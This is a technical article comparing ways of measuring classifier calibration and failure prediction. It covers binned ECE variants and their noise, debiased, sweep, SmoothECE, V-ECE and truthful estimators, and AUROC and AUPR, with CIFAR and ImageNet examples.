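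When most predictions fall in the top confidence bin, the ECE depends mostly on that bin, which groups confidences of 0.94 and 0.99999 together. If the network is overconfident at one end of the bin and underconfident at the other, the errors cancel.

The remaining CIFAR-10 images, fewer than 700, are spread over the other bins and add much of the noise. In a calibrated bin with n_b images and accuracy p, the number of correct predictions differs from its expected value by about √(2n_b p(1 − p)/π) on average. This is 5.4 images for a top bin with 9,300 images and an accuracy of 0.995, and 2.6 for a bin with 50 images and an accuracy of 0.7. The top bin holds 186 times as many images but adds only about twice as much noise.

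To form equal-mass bins, researchers sort the test images by confidence and split them into groups of the same size, for example 15 groups of about 667. Most of the bins then cover confidences near 1, where most of the images fall.

Equal-mass bins have a disadvantage at low confidences. By the fitted CIFAR-10 curve, the lowest of 15 bins covers nearly everything from 0.1 to 0.93, so overconfidence and underconfidence can again cancel within it. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Many more bins would narrow the range but make every bin noisier. The bin edges also depend on the network's confidences, so two networks have different bins.

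The choice of bins can change how correction methods rank. Zhan and Shen report ECE with both equal-width and equal-mass bins for 13 methods on CIFAR-10. Histogram binning ranks fifth with equal-width bins, at 0.86%, and last with equal-mass bins, at 2.28%. This is probably because it gives many confident images nearly the same probability, whether they are easy or hard, a problem that can show up in narrower bins but is hidden in a wide top bin.

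### Estimators that correct for noise

The debiased estimator subtracts the expected effect of noise from each bin. Bröcker, and separately Ferro and Fricker, proposed it for weather forecasts in 2012. It applies to the squared gap, for which the correction is simple. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed accuracy. The estimator therefore replaces (acc_b − conf_b)² with

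(acc_b − conf_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1).

Suppose a bin holds 667 images with an average confidence of 0.95, and 638 of the predictions are right, for an accuracy of 0.9565. Subtracting the correction, 0.000062, from the squared gap, 0.000043, gives the bin a contribution of −0.00002. Negative contributions are necessary because they cancel the positive ones over many calibrated bins.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its value, the ordinary estimator needs a number of images proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased estimator needs a number proportional only to the square root of the number of bins. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with a recalibrated VGG-16 network, drawing small samples from 7,000 test images and comparing each estimate with the value for all 7,000. The debiased estimates were much closer with 100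 bins, but the results were mixed with ten. In a related experiment, they could confirm a calibration error below 1.5% for a model with 100 output bins using the debiased estimator, but for only 15 output bins using the ordinary one.

No such simple formula exists for the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute values, so Kumar and colleagues simulate the noise instead. They draw a new accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution around the observed accuracy, recompute the ECE, and average over many draws. They estimate the bias as this average minus the original ECE, then subtract it from the original ECE.

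They call the procedure a heuristic. Its simulation starts from observed gaps that already contain noise, so it underestimates the bias when the classifier is well calibrated. According to the formula for the noise floor, the procedure removes only √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the floor for a perfectly calibrated classifier. A floor of 0.67 points would fall to about 0.39.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the sweep estimator, which chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with one equal-mass bin and adds one bin at a time until accuracy decreases from a less confident bin to a more confident one. It then uses the previous number of bins.

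The reasoning is that a sensible classifier should not become less accurate as its confidence rises, so any decrease must come from noise in bins that are too small. For model B, accuracy never decreases as confidence rises, so the sweep continues until each image has its own bin and gives the correct value, 0.188.

### Testing the estimators on simulated data

An estimator's bias is hard to measure on real test sets because nobody knows the true calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues therefore simulated data whose true calibration error they could calculate. They started from ten real sets of model outputs: four architectures on CIFAR-10, the same four on CIFAR-100, and two networks on ImageNet. For each set, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the accuracy at each confidence.

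The two curves determine the true calibration error exactly. Roelofs and colleagues drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves for each setting, applied the estimators to them, and compared the average estimate with the true value. They measured calibration error as a root mean square, which gives larger numbers than the ordinary ECE. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, their binned estimate was 6.67%, while Guo and colleagues report an ECE of 4.60% for a network of the same design.

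Equal-mass bins gave less biased ECE estimates than equal-width bins on all three datasets, with the ordinary, debiased and sweep estimators. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences are less skewed. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. The dataset affected the bias more than the architecture did.

As expected from the noise floor, the bias was largest for well-calibrated models. Even with 5,000 images, the standard estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could be 2 points too high. With 200 images, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of confidences.

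The sweep estimator had the lowest bias on the realistic simulations, with an average absolute bias of 0.347, compared with 0.504 for the debiased estimator. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator had lower bias than the sweep. The best number of bins for these models is four or fewer, and the sweep uses too many. An estimator that uses a smooth kernel instead of bins had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models, but by far the most on the realistic simulations.

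Roelofs and colleagues also checked whether the bias leads to choosing the wrong correction method. For each of the ten models, they used the calibration error calculated from fitted curves as a reference to choose the best of three methods (histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression). The standard estimate with 15 equal-width bins gave the same choice as the reference for three models, and the sweep estimator did so for seven. All seven were CIFAR models, and neither estimator matched the reference on ImageNet.

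The comparison covers only ten cases, and the estimators differed in just four. All four favoured the sweep, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two were equally good. The comparison may also be biased towards the sweep, because every accuracy curve that Roelofs and colleagues considered rises steadily with confidence, as the sweep assumes. The fits are imperfect too, since the binned error of the simulated data differed from that of the real data by 0.7 to 3.4 points.

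A separate simulation measured how many images a statistical test needs to detect miscalibration with a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting an error of 2% took more than the 10,000 images in a CIFAR test set. With fewer than 500 images, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%.

These thresholds do not carry over directly to CIFAR, because the simulation spread the confidences evenly between 0 and 1, and predictions with confidence near 0.5 are much noisier than those near 1. With 15 equal-mass bins and 10,000 images, the noise floor is about 1.2 points for evenly spread confidences and 0.67 points when every confidence is 0.95. Smaller errors should therefore be detectable on CIFAR-10, where most confidences are near 1.

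Sampling noise matters more during training, when some methods minimise calibration error on small batches of images. With 128 images, 15 equal-mass bins and 95% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 6 points. Roelofs and colleagues warn that such training may be flawed when a batch holds fewer than about 1,000 images.

### Rankings that change with the variant

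The number and type of bins are only two of the choices behind a calibration figure. Nixon and colleagues combined five choices with two options each, which gives 32 variants:

- equal-width or equal-mass bins
- only the predicted class, or all classes
- all classes pooled, or each class separately
- all probabilities, or only those above 0.01
- absolute or squared gaps

They then ranked eight correction methods for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with every variant. Six of the eight came first under at least one variant. Temperature scaling came first under the usual ECE and three closely related variants, all with equal-width bins. Changing only the usual ECE's bins to equal-mass ones dropped temperature scaling to fifth and put a form of histogram binning first.

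A recalibration method does well on the metric it resembles. For example, ordinary histogram binning pools the probabilities of all classes, as the usual ECE does, while a second version bins each class separately.

| Metric on CIFAR-10 | Uncorrected | Histogram binning, pooled | Histogram binning, per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ECE | 0.0245 | 0.0070 | 0.0132 |
| ECE computed per class | 0.0301 | 0.0212 | 0.0189 |

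Pooled histogram binning removes 71% of the error by the usual ECE but only 30% when the metric treats each class separately.

Nixon and colleagues also varied the number of bins between 10 and 50 and measured how well the resulting rankings of methods agreed, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlation averaged 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins, so the number of bins often changes the order of the methods under either scheme. They recommend equal-mass bins because of the higher correlation. (Their printed formula sums absolute rank differences and cannot give a value below 0.62 for eight methods, so they presumably used the standard formula, which squares the differences.)

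A second experiment gives equal-mass bins less support. Nixon and colleagues used each variant of ECE to rank ten networks of the same architecture, then measured how well the rankings agreed. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between rankings was 0.58 among variants with equal-width bins and 0.51 among those with equal-mass bins. It was also higher for equal-width bins on two simpler datasets.

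Nixon and colleagues developed adaptive calibration error (ACE), which uses equal-mass bins for each class separately and averages the gaps over all bins and classes. The CIFAR-100 test set produces a million class probabilities, nearly all close to zero. These fill most of the bins and hide the gaps that matter, so thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) ignores probabilities below a cut-off such as 0.01.

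The cut-off can also change the result. Ashukha and colleagues applied TACE to several ensemble methods with a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100, each at its best temperature, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the cut-off and the number of bins. They conclude that TACE can describe the calibration of one model but is unreliable for comparing models, partly because its bias differs between models.

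The published formulas for TACE also differ in scale. Ashukha and colleagues weight each gap by the bin's share of the images and then divide by the number of bins, whereas Nixon and colleagues only average the gaps. With 15 bins, Ashukha's formula gives values at least 15 times smaller, so TACE values are comparable only between papers that use the same formula.

### How many bins to use

Theory gives a rule for how the number of bins should grow with the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound both errors for classifiers with two classes. They assume that accuracy changes by at most L times the change in confidence. For B equal-width bins and n test images, the average distance between the binned ECE and the true calibration error is then at most

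(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/n).

The first term limits the error hidden by cancellation and shrinks as bins are added. The second limits the effect of noise and grows as bins are added. Their sum is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n. The remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many images. The same rates hold for equal-mass bins. Futami and Fujisawa show that a smoother relation between confidence and accuracy would not make binning converge faster, though it would help other kinds of estimator.

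The bound is too loose to be useful for CIFAR. With L = 1 and 10,000 images, it is smallest at about 49 bins, where it guarantees only that the ECE is within 0.12 of the true calibration error, and most CIFAR-10 networks have an ECE below 0.05. In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa set the number of bins to the cube root of n, which would be 21 bins for a CIFAR test set.

The best number of bins also depends on the calibration error being estimated. A few bins work best for a nearly calibrated network, as in the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, because there is little miscalibration for wide bins to hide. A badly calibrated network needs more bins to show where it is miscalibrated. Researchers who don't know in advance how well calibrated a network is can report the ECE for several numbers of bins, together with the noise floor for each. If the ECE rises no faster than the noise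 floor as they add bins, the rise isn't evidence of hidden miscalibration.

Researchers have not settled on a standard number of bins. In 2026 Zhao and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, while two of those colleagues, Zhan and Shen, used ten in the tables of another paper and 15 in its reliability diagrams. Both groups applied temperature scaling to ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 held-out images. Their ECEs were almost the same before scaling, at 3.09% and 3.13%, but differed after it, at 1.69% and 0.96%. The papers also used different random seeds, so the published figures do not show how much of this difference comes from the bins.

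## Calibration measures without fixed bins

Estimating calibration error requires combining images with similar confidences, because a test set rarely contains two images with exactly the same confidence. Fixed bins are one way to combine them, but other methods do so without bin edges.

### No estimator works for every classifier

More data does not remove this difficulty. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) give a limit on how accurately the squared calibration error can be estimated. This error is the average of (a(c) − c)², where a(c) is the accuracy at confidence c. If a classifier's confidences cover a small interval around some value c, then for any estimator and any number of test images, there is a data distribution for which the average estimate is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2.

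To see why, suppose all confidences lie very close to 0.8, and consider two cases. In the first, every answer has an 80% chance of being right, so the classifier is calibrated and its squared calibration error is 0. In the second, answers are always right at 80% of the confidence values and always wrong at the other 20%, with the two kinds of values mixed in no recognisable pattern. The squared calibration error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If no confidence occurs twice, a test set looks the same in both cases, with 80% right answers scattered at random. An estimator therefore gives the same value on average in both, and that value is off by at least 0.08 in one of them.

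As with binned estimates, ruling out the second world requires an assumption about how smoothly accuracy changes with confidence. For a fixed classifier, some estimators approach the true error as the test set grows, but without that assumption we cannot know how many images are enough.

### Comparing neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure called rankECE that needs no bins. If two images have the same confidence c and independent outcomes o and o′ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the average of (o − c)(o′ − c) is exactly (a(c) − c)². Two images with identical confidence rarely exist, so rankECE sorts the test images by confidence and pairs each one with the next:

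rankECE = (1/n) Σ_i (o_i − c_i)(o_{i+1} − c_{i+1}).

The expected value of rankECE is never above the squared calibration error. On n test images, it falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up and down movement of the gap between accuracy and confidence as confidence goes from 0 to 1. If the gap rises from 0 to 0.1 and falls back to 0, V is 0.2, and on 10,000 images the shortfall is at most 0.00012. The shortfall can be large on a very small test set. In the ten-image example, Model B's rankECE is 0.080 instead of 0.162 because its two mistakes form only one pair.

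The fine resolution makes rankECE noisy. For a calibrated classifier that gives all 10,000 images a confidence of 0.95, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives rankECE a standard deviation of 0.000475. The debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins has a standard deviation of about 0.000026, 18 times smaller. A test at the 5% level would detect miscalibration only if rankECE exceeded 0.00078, which corresponds to a root-mean-square calibration error of 2.8 percentage points. Most CIFAR-10 networks have a smaller error than that after temperature scaling.

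Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on simulated data and on four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. RankECE was closer to the reference value than binned estimates, and the quality of the binned estimates depended heavily on the number of bins. Ten bins worked well for two of the four language models and poorly for the other two. Chatterjee and Barber did not test rankECE on image classifiers.

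### Distance to the nearest calibrated classifier

Another defect of calibration error, unrelated to sample size, is that a tiny change in the confidences can change it greatly. Model A gives all ten images a confidence of 0.80, and its ECE is 0. If its confidence on the eight right answers rises to 0.8001, the answers at 0.8001 are all right and those at 0.80 are all wrong, so the ECE jumps to 0.32. The usual 15 equal-width bins give the same jump because they have an edge at 0.80.

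Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, therefore propose a different target, the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the classifier perfectly calibrated. For the altered model A it is at most 0.00008, since moving eight of the ten confidences back by 0.0001 is enough. They call a measure consistent if the distance bounds it from above and below, up to constant factors and powers. Plain ECE is not consistent because it can be large when the distance is almost zero.

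The exact distance to calibration depends on the images as well as the confidences and outcomes. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues note that no finite number of samples is enough to estimate it. A measure that uses only confidences and outcomes can at best determine it up to a square, so a measured value of 0.04 might correspond to a distance near 0.04 or near 0.0016.

### SmoothECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, developed a consistent measure that resembles ECE and has its own reliability diagram. SmoothECE computes each image's residual, the outcome minus the confidence. It spreads each residual over the neighbouring confidences with a Gaussian curve of width σ, adds up the curves, and integrates the absolute value of the sum. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their confidences are close together compared with σ, and count separately if they are far apart. The Gaussian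 is reflected at 0 and 1 to keep all its weight within the range of possible confidences.

SmoothECE sets the smoothing width σ equal to the calibration error measured at that width. Exactly one σ satisfies this condition, because a larger σ never increases the measured error, and a binary search finds it quickly. This σ is also the SmoothECE value, so a badly calibrated classifier gets wide smoothing and a well-calibrated one gets narrow smoothing. Błasiok and Nakkiran stress that smoothing is part of the definition and would be necessary even with unlimited data, because the jumps in plain ECE do not disappear with more images.

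The table compares SmoothECE with the usual ECE on the ten images.

| Model | ECE, 15 equal-width bins | SmoothECE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A, right answers at 0.8001 | 0.320 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| B after temperature scaling (T = 1.56) | 0.214 | 0.14 |

SmoothECE hardly reacts to the small change in model A. It also falls when temperature scaling improves model B, whereas the 15-bin ECE rises.

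If d is the distance to calibration, SmoothECE lies between d/2 and 2√d. Given unlimited data, it is also never larger than the true calibration error. The bounds involving d are loose at values typical of CIFAR networks. For example, a SmoothECE of 0.04 is consistent with any distance from 0.0004 to 0.08.

SmoothECE can also hide miscalibration near the top of the scale. When its value is 0.04, the smoothing width is 0.04 too, so residuals at confidences of 0.95 and 0.99 largely blend. Most CIFAR-10 images have confidences in that region. Błasiok and Nakkiran also define versions that use other distances between probabilities, including one based on log-odds. That version treats the step from 0.95 to 0.99 as much larger than the step from 0.50 to 0.54 and suits NLL better.

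### V-ECE

V-ECE estimates the true calibration error by measuring how much recalibration reduces the loss. For squared error and KL divergence, this reduction equals the calibration error under a matching proper score, but no fixed proper score gives the absolute gaps that ECE averages. Under any fixed proper score, the penalty for a slightly wrong probability shrinks faster than the error at almost every probability, whereas an absolute gap shrinks in proportion to the error. Berta and colleagues solved this in 2026 by using a different proper score for each prediction, with a kink at that prediction.

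For the confidence of the predicted class, the resulting procedure is simple:

1. Split the test images into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function g on four parts, using only the confidences and whether the answers were right.
3. For each image in the fifth part, check whether g raises or lowers the confidence c. If g raises it, the image contributes o − c. If g lowers it, the image contributes c − o.
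4. Repeat this for the other parts and average the contributions of all images. Replace a negative average with 0.

Only the direction of the correction matters. At confidence c, where the accuracy is a, an image contributes |a − c| on average if g moves the confidence the right way, and −|a − c| if it moves it the wrong way. Mistakes about the direction are most likely where the gap between a and c is small, and there they have little effect. For model B, the correct directions give 0.188, and getting the direction wrong for all eight correctly classified images would lower this only to 0.172.

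Before clipping, the average is in expectation a lower bound on the true calibration error, because no choice of directions can give a higher expected value. An image's label is not used to choose its direction, so noise cannot systematically raise the estimate. Binned ECE sets each bin's direction from the same images it then averages, so every chance gap counts as positive. Clipping can raise the expected value slightly above the true error, by at most one standard deviation of the estimate.

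Calibration error has no unbiased estimator. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 0.5 to an event whose true probability is θ, so its calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimator based on n outcomes is a polynomial in θ, but |θ − 0.5| is not, because it has a corner at 0.5.

The standard version of V-ECE first fits temperature scaling and then uses gradient-boosted decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 samples for two classes on a laptop, or 16 seconds for a CIFAR test set.

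### The V-ECE benchmark

To compare estimators against a known calibration error, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers on tabular data. They trained a separate model to predict the true labels from each classifier's outputs, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them three times. They compared 17 binary estimators and 5 multiclass estimators. Eight of the 17 and four of the 5 were versions of V-ECE with different recalibration functions.

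With more than two classes, standard V-ECE was the most accurate estimator for all three kinds of calibration error in the test. The only competitor outside the V-ECE family, a kernel method, overestimated the error in 99% of the draws. With two classes and the squared error, standard V-ECE was significantly better than the other 15 estimators, including the debiased one, except one of its own variants, which was level with it.

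The two-class results for absolute gaps are the closest to the usual ECE on CIFAR, where each answer is either right or wrong. In those results, a V-ECE variant came first. The standard version tied with two other variants and with ordinary ECE in 15 equal-mass bins, and it beat the remaining 11 estimators, including the usual ECE in equal-width bins and SmoothECE, although SmoothECE is designed to measure something else. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same images overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants.

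V-ECE often underestimates calibration error. In Berta and colleagues' benchmark, its median estimate was 84% of the true absolute error with two classes and 72% with more, but only 37% and 30% of the true squared error. On two-class datasets, estimators that fit and evaluate on the same examples were better than V-ECE at ranking the eight models for each dataset by absolute calibration error. The benchmark contains no image classifiers and no dataset with more than 26 classes, so V-ECE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is unknown.

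### Overconfidence and underconfidence

V-ECE can also split the calibration error into overconfidence, which comes from images whose confidence g lowers, and underconfidence, which comes from images whose confidence g raises. The table shows the split for model B before and after temperature scaling.

| Model B | Overconfidence | Underconfidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 0.180 | 0.008 | 0.188 |
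| After scaling, T = 1.56 | 0.130 | 0.084 | 0.214 |

The total alone does not show that scaling replaced part of the overconfidence with underconfidence.

### Truthful measures

A calibration measure is truthful if a classifier minimizes its expected value by reporting the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, point out that the established calibration measures are not truthful on finite samples.

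*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the failure with n yes-or-no events whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A forecaster who reports these probabilities never uses the same number twice, so the observed frequency for each reported probability is 0 or 1, and the average gap between the two is about 1/3, however large n is. A forecaster who always says 0.5 puts all the events in one group, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to about 0.003 with 10,000 events.

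Binning reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 15 bins and 10,000 events, the honest forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.012, still almost four times that of the forecaster who always predicts 0.5. Hartline and colleagues proved that replacing all forecasts with their average never raises any of the usual measures, whatever the labels are. The same is true of SmoothECE, because its integral is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and equals that difference when all forecasts are the same.

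Squared errors allow a repair. For each bin, add up the differences between forecast and outcome, square the sum, add the squares over all bins, and divide by n². If p_i is the true probability of event i and r_i the reported one, the expected value is

(1/n²) Σ_b (Σ_{i in b} (r_i − p_i))² + (1/n²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i).

The second term is the noise in the outcomes, which no report can change. The first term is never negative and is zero when every report is true, so honest reporting always achieves the minimum.

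The usual squared binned error divides each bin's squared sum by the number of images in the bin. Its noise term therefore depends on how the reported confidences group the images, and a forecaster can lower it by putting them all into one bin. Equal-mass bins prevent this because every bin holds the same number of images whatever the reported confidences are. With equal-mass bins, the usual squared error differs from the truthful one only by a constant factor.

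Hartline and colleagues also designed a truthful measure that doesn't require choosing a number of bins. It splits the forecasts into two groups at a cut-off, computes the squared sums for both groups, and averages the result over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. The measure handles yes-or-no forecasts, and Lu and colleagues extended the approach to many classes by averaging the squared error over the classes.

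Top-label confidence needs a further correction, because the reported probabilities also determine which class the measure uses. Suppose every CIFAR-10 image is a cat with probability 0.5, a dog with probability 0.4 and a frog with probability 0.1. A classifier that reports these probabilities answers "cat" with confidence 0.5, and its noise term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per image. A second classifier that gives all ten classes 0.1, with ties going to "frog", is right 10% of the time, and its noise term is only 0.09. The second classifier would get the better score despite being right far less often. Lu and colleagues add the error rate divided by n, which changes the two terms to 0.75 and 0.99, so the first classifier gets the better score.

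### The MobileNetV3 experiment

Lu and colleagues tested their measures on CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned nine ImageNet-pretrained networks for 100 epochs, saving checkpoints along the way. They split the 10,000 test images in half, fitted a temperature for every checkpoint on one half and computed all results on the other. They trained MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network designed for phones, 40 times on different amounts of data, from 2.5% of the training images to all of them.

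The table gives the rank correlation between classification error and each calibration measure across the MobileNetV3 checkpoints. A value near 1 means that more accurate checkpoints also look better calibrated, and a negative value means that they look worse calibrated.

| Measure | 5 bins | 20 bins | 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ECE, equal-width bins | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Truthful top-label error | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
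| Truthful classwise error | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With the usual ECE, the conclusion reverses between 5 and 2,000 bins. The truthful classwise error gives nearly the same ranking across that range, and the truthful top-label error keeps a positive correlation, though a weak one at 5 bins. The reversal occurs only within this one architecture; across all nine networks, the usual ECE had a correlation of 0.60 even with 5 bins.

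Lu and colleagues regard the reversal as an artefact of a measure that is not truthful. However, agreement with classification error is a questionable standard for a calibration measure, because an accurate network can be poorly calibrated. With 5 bins, the usual ECE may reflect real miscalibration that remains after temperature scaling and is slightly larger in the more accurate checkpoints. With 2,000 bins, which hold 2.5 test images each on average, it mostly measures noise, which is smaller for networks that make fewer mistakes.

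The truthful errors also contain a noise term that favors more accurate classifiers. For a classwise-calibrated classifier, the truthful classwise error is on average the Brier score divided by a constant, so it ranks such networks exactly as the Brier score does. For the top-label version, multiplied by n, the noise term is about 0.44 if every confidence is 0.75 and 75% of predictions are correct. With 5,000 images, a calibration gap of 2 percentage points in every bin adds 0.4 with 5 bins but only 0.001 with 2,000 bins. The rankings are therefore stable partly because the truthful errors measure overall prediction quality, which ECE was meant to leave out. Lu and colleagues restrict their ranking guarantee to networks that are already nearly calibrated.

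### The case for a binned number

Binned ECE is easy to interpret because a reader can find each bin's gap in the reliability diagram. Błasiok and Nakkiran believe this link to the diagram partly explains why binned ECE has stayed popular despite better-founded alternatives. A binned value is also the only one researchers can compare with most published CIFAR results, provided the bins match.

The V-ECE benchmark also gives binning some support, since 15 equal-mass bins matched standard V-ECE for absolute gaps with two classes. Błasiok and colleagues advise anyone who must use bins to shift all the edges by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance to calibration. With 15 bins this adds 0.067, more than the whole ECE of most CIFAR-10 networks, so bins with this guarantee are much less useful here.

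The new measures have spread slowly. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) describes ECE as by far the most common calibration measure, and the 2026 CIFAR papers discussed earlier still report it. SmoothECE has some users. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) includes a smoothed reliability diagram, with a width of 0.1, and reports that it mostly agrees with the binned one. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises SmoothECE diagrams for leaving out sharpness, a measure of how informative the predictions are. This omission made histogram binning and isotonic regression hard to compare. The paper also had to reduce its test data to 5,000 points because of memory limits.

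*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists two different measures called Smooth ECE, one of which smooths the outcomes with a fixed width of 0.01, and a third measure called smooth calibration error. A paper that reports a "smooth" calibration error therefore needs to state which formula or software it used.

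## AUC: ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and papers on classifier confidence use it for several different areas. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, the positive cases are a classifier's right answers, the negative cases are its wrong answers, and the score is usually its confidence.

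With R right answers and W wrong ones, there are R × W pairs of a right and a wrong answer. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and a tie counts as half a pair:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (R × W).

A perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses the same rule for ties. Some papers, such as *ShiftGuard* (2026), treat errors as the positive cases and use a score that rises with uncertainty, which gives the same AUC. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, as the cut-off varies.

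Models A and B from the ten-image example each have eight right answers and two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model A gives every image a confidence of 0.80, so all 16 pairs are ties and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.90, so all 16 pairs are in the correct order and its AUROC is 1.0. ECE, where lower is better, ranks the two models in the opposite order, with 0 for A and 0.188 for B.

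AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a model is calibrated. A low ECE doesn't show that a model ranks its answers well, either. *Expert load matters* (Sangalli, Erdil and Konukoglu, 2023) gives an example of two models that each classify three of five images correctly and have the same ECE with five bins, but one is better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

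### Precision-recall areas

AUROC does not account for how rare errors are, which matters to anyone who has to review the doubtful images. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 93.24% for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The cut-off that keeps 95% of the right answers also keeps 32.85% of the wrong ones. Other figures in the paper's table imply that the model gets about 435 of the 10,000 test images wrong. The cut-off therefore rejects about 478 right answers and 292 wrong ones, so only 38% of the rejected images are errors.

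Precision-recall curves show this. If errors are the positive cases, precision is the share of flagged images that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the cut-off flags. For random scores, the area under the curve (AUPR) is roughly the share of positive cases, so for this network it is about 4% when errors are the positive cases and 96% when right answers are. The Wide ResNet's AUPR is 43.38% for errors, far above the random baseline, and 99.59% for right answers, only about 4 percentage points above it.

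AUPR is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on the error rate. Zhu and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet has a lower AUROC on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 (85.0% against 90.8%) but a much higher AUPR for errors (about 66% against 44%). It misclassifies about 28% of images on CIFAR-100 and about 6% on CIFAR-10, so a flagged image is more likely to be an error on CIFAR-100 even though the ranking is worse.

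Plain confidence can find errors about as well as more elaborate scores. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.801 for its specially designed reliability score. The largest class probability and the entropy of the probabilities both reach about 0.80 on the same task.

### Temperature scaling and the order of images

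Temperature scaling can change how a classifier ranks its answers when there are ten classes, but not when there are two. Papers often state that it cannot change the ranking. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) makes this claim about the pixels of an image, and Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, makes it about a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits. A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so the order never changes. With more classes, the confidence is

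1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T)),

where the sum runs over the classes that the network did not predict and d_j is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class j. Different images have different patterns of gaps, and these respond differently to T.

Suppose image 1's top logit is 4 higher than its other nine logits, which are all equal. Image 2's second-highest logit is 1.5 below its top one, and the other eight are so low that they hardly matter.

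| T | Confidence on image 1 | Confidence on image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.679 |

The network is more confident about image 1 at T = 1 and about image 2 at T = 2. The order changes when 9 exp(−4/T) = exp(−1.5/T), at T = 2.5 / ln 9 ≈ 1.14. This is below the temperatures of 1.33 to 1.39 that temperature scaling gave for the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier. The order depends mostly on the gap to the closest rival at low temperatures and on the average gap to all rivals at high temperatures.

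If the prediction for image 1 is right and the one for image 2 is wrong, the swap lowers the AUROC, and in the opposite case it raises it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give a similar example with three classes in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Two images swap places whenever their confidence curves cross at a temperature between 1 and the fitted temperature. That range can be wide, so Rabanser and Papernot overstate their case when they argue that swaps affect only a vanishingly small share of images because the curves cross at isolated temperatures.

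In experiments on CIFAR, temperature scaling has a small net effect on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found that fitting the temperature on validation images made error detection slightly worse, and that even fitting it on the test images improved it only negligibly. Rabanser and Papernot trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-100, and temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all three but hardly changed how well their confidences separated right from wrong answers.

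The effect can be larger on ImageNet. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 pretrained networks and found that temperature scaling usually raised the AUROC. The networks that gained tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, and those with a temperature above 1 tended to lose. CIFAR networks are usually overconfident and need a temperature above 1, which is consistent with the small losses Zhu and colleagues found.

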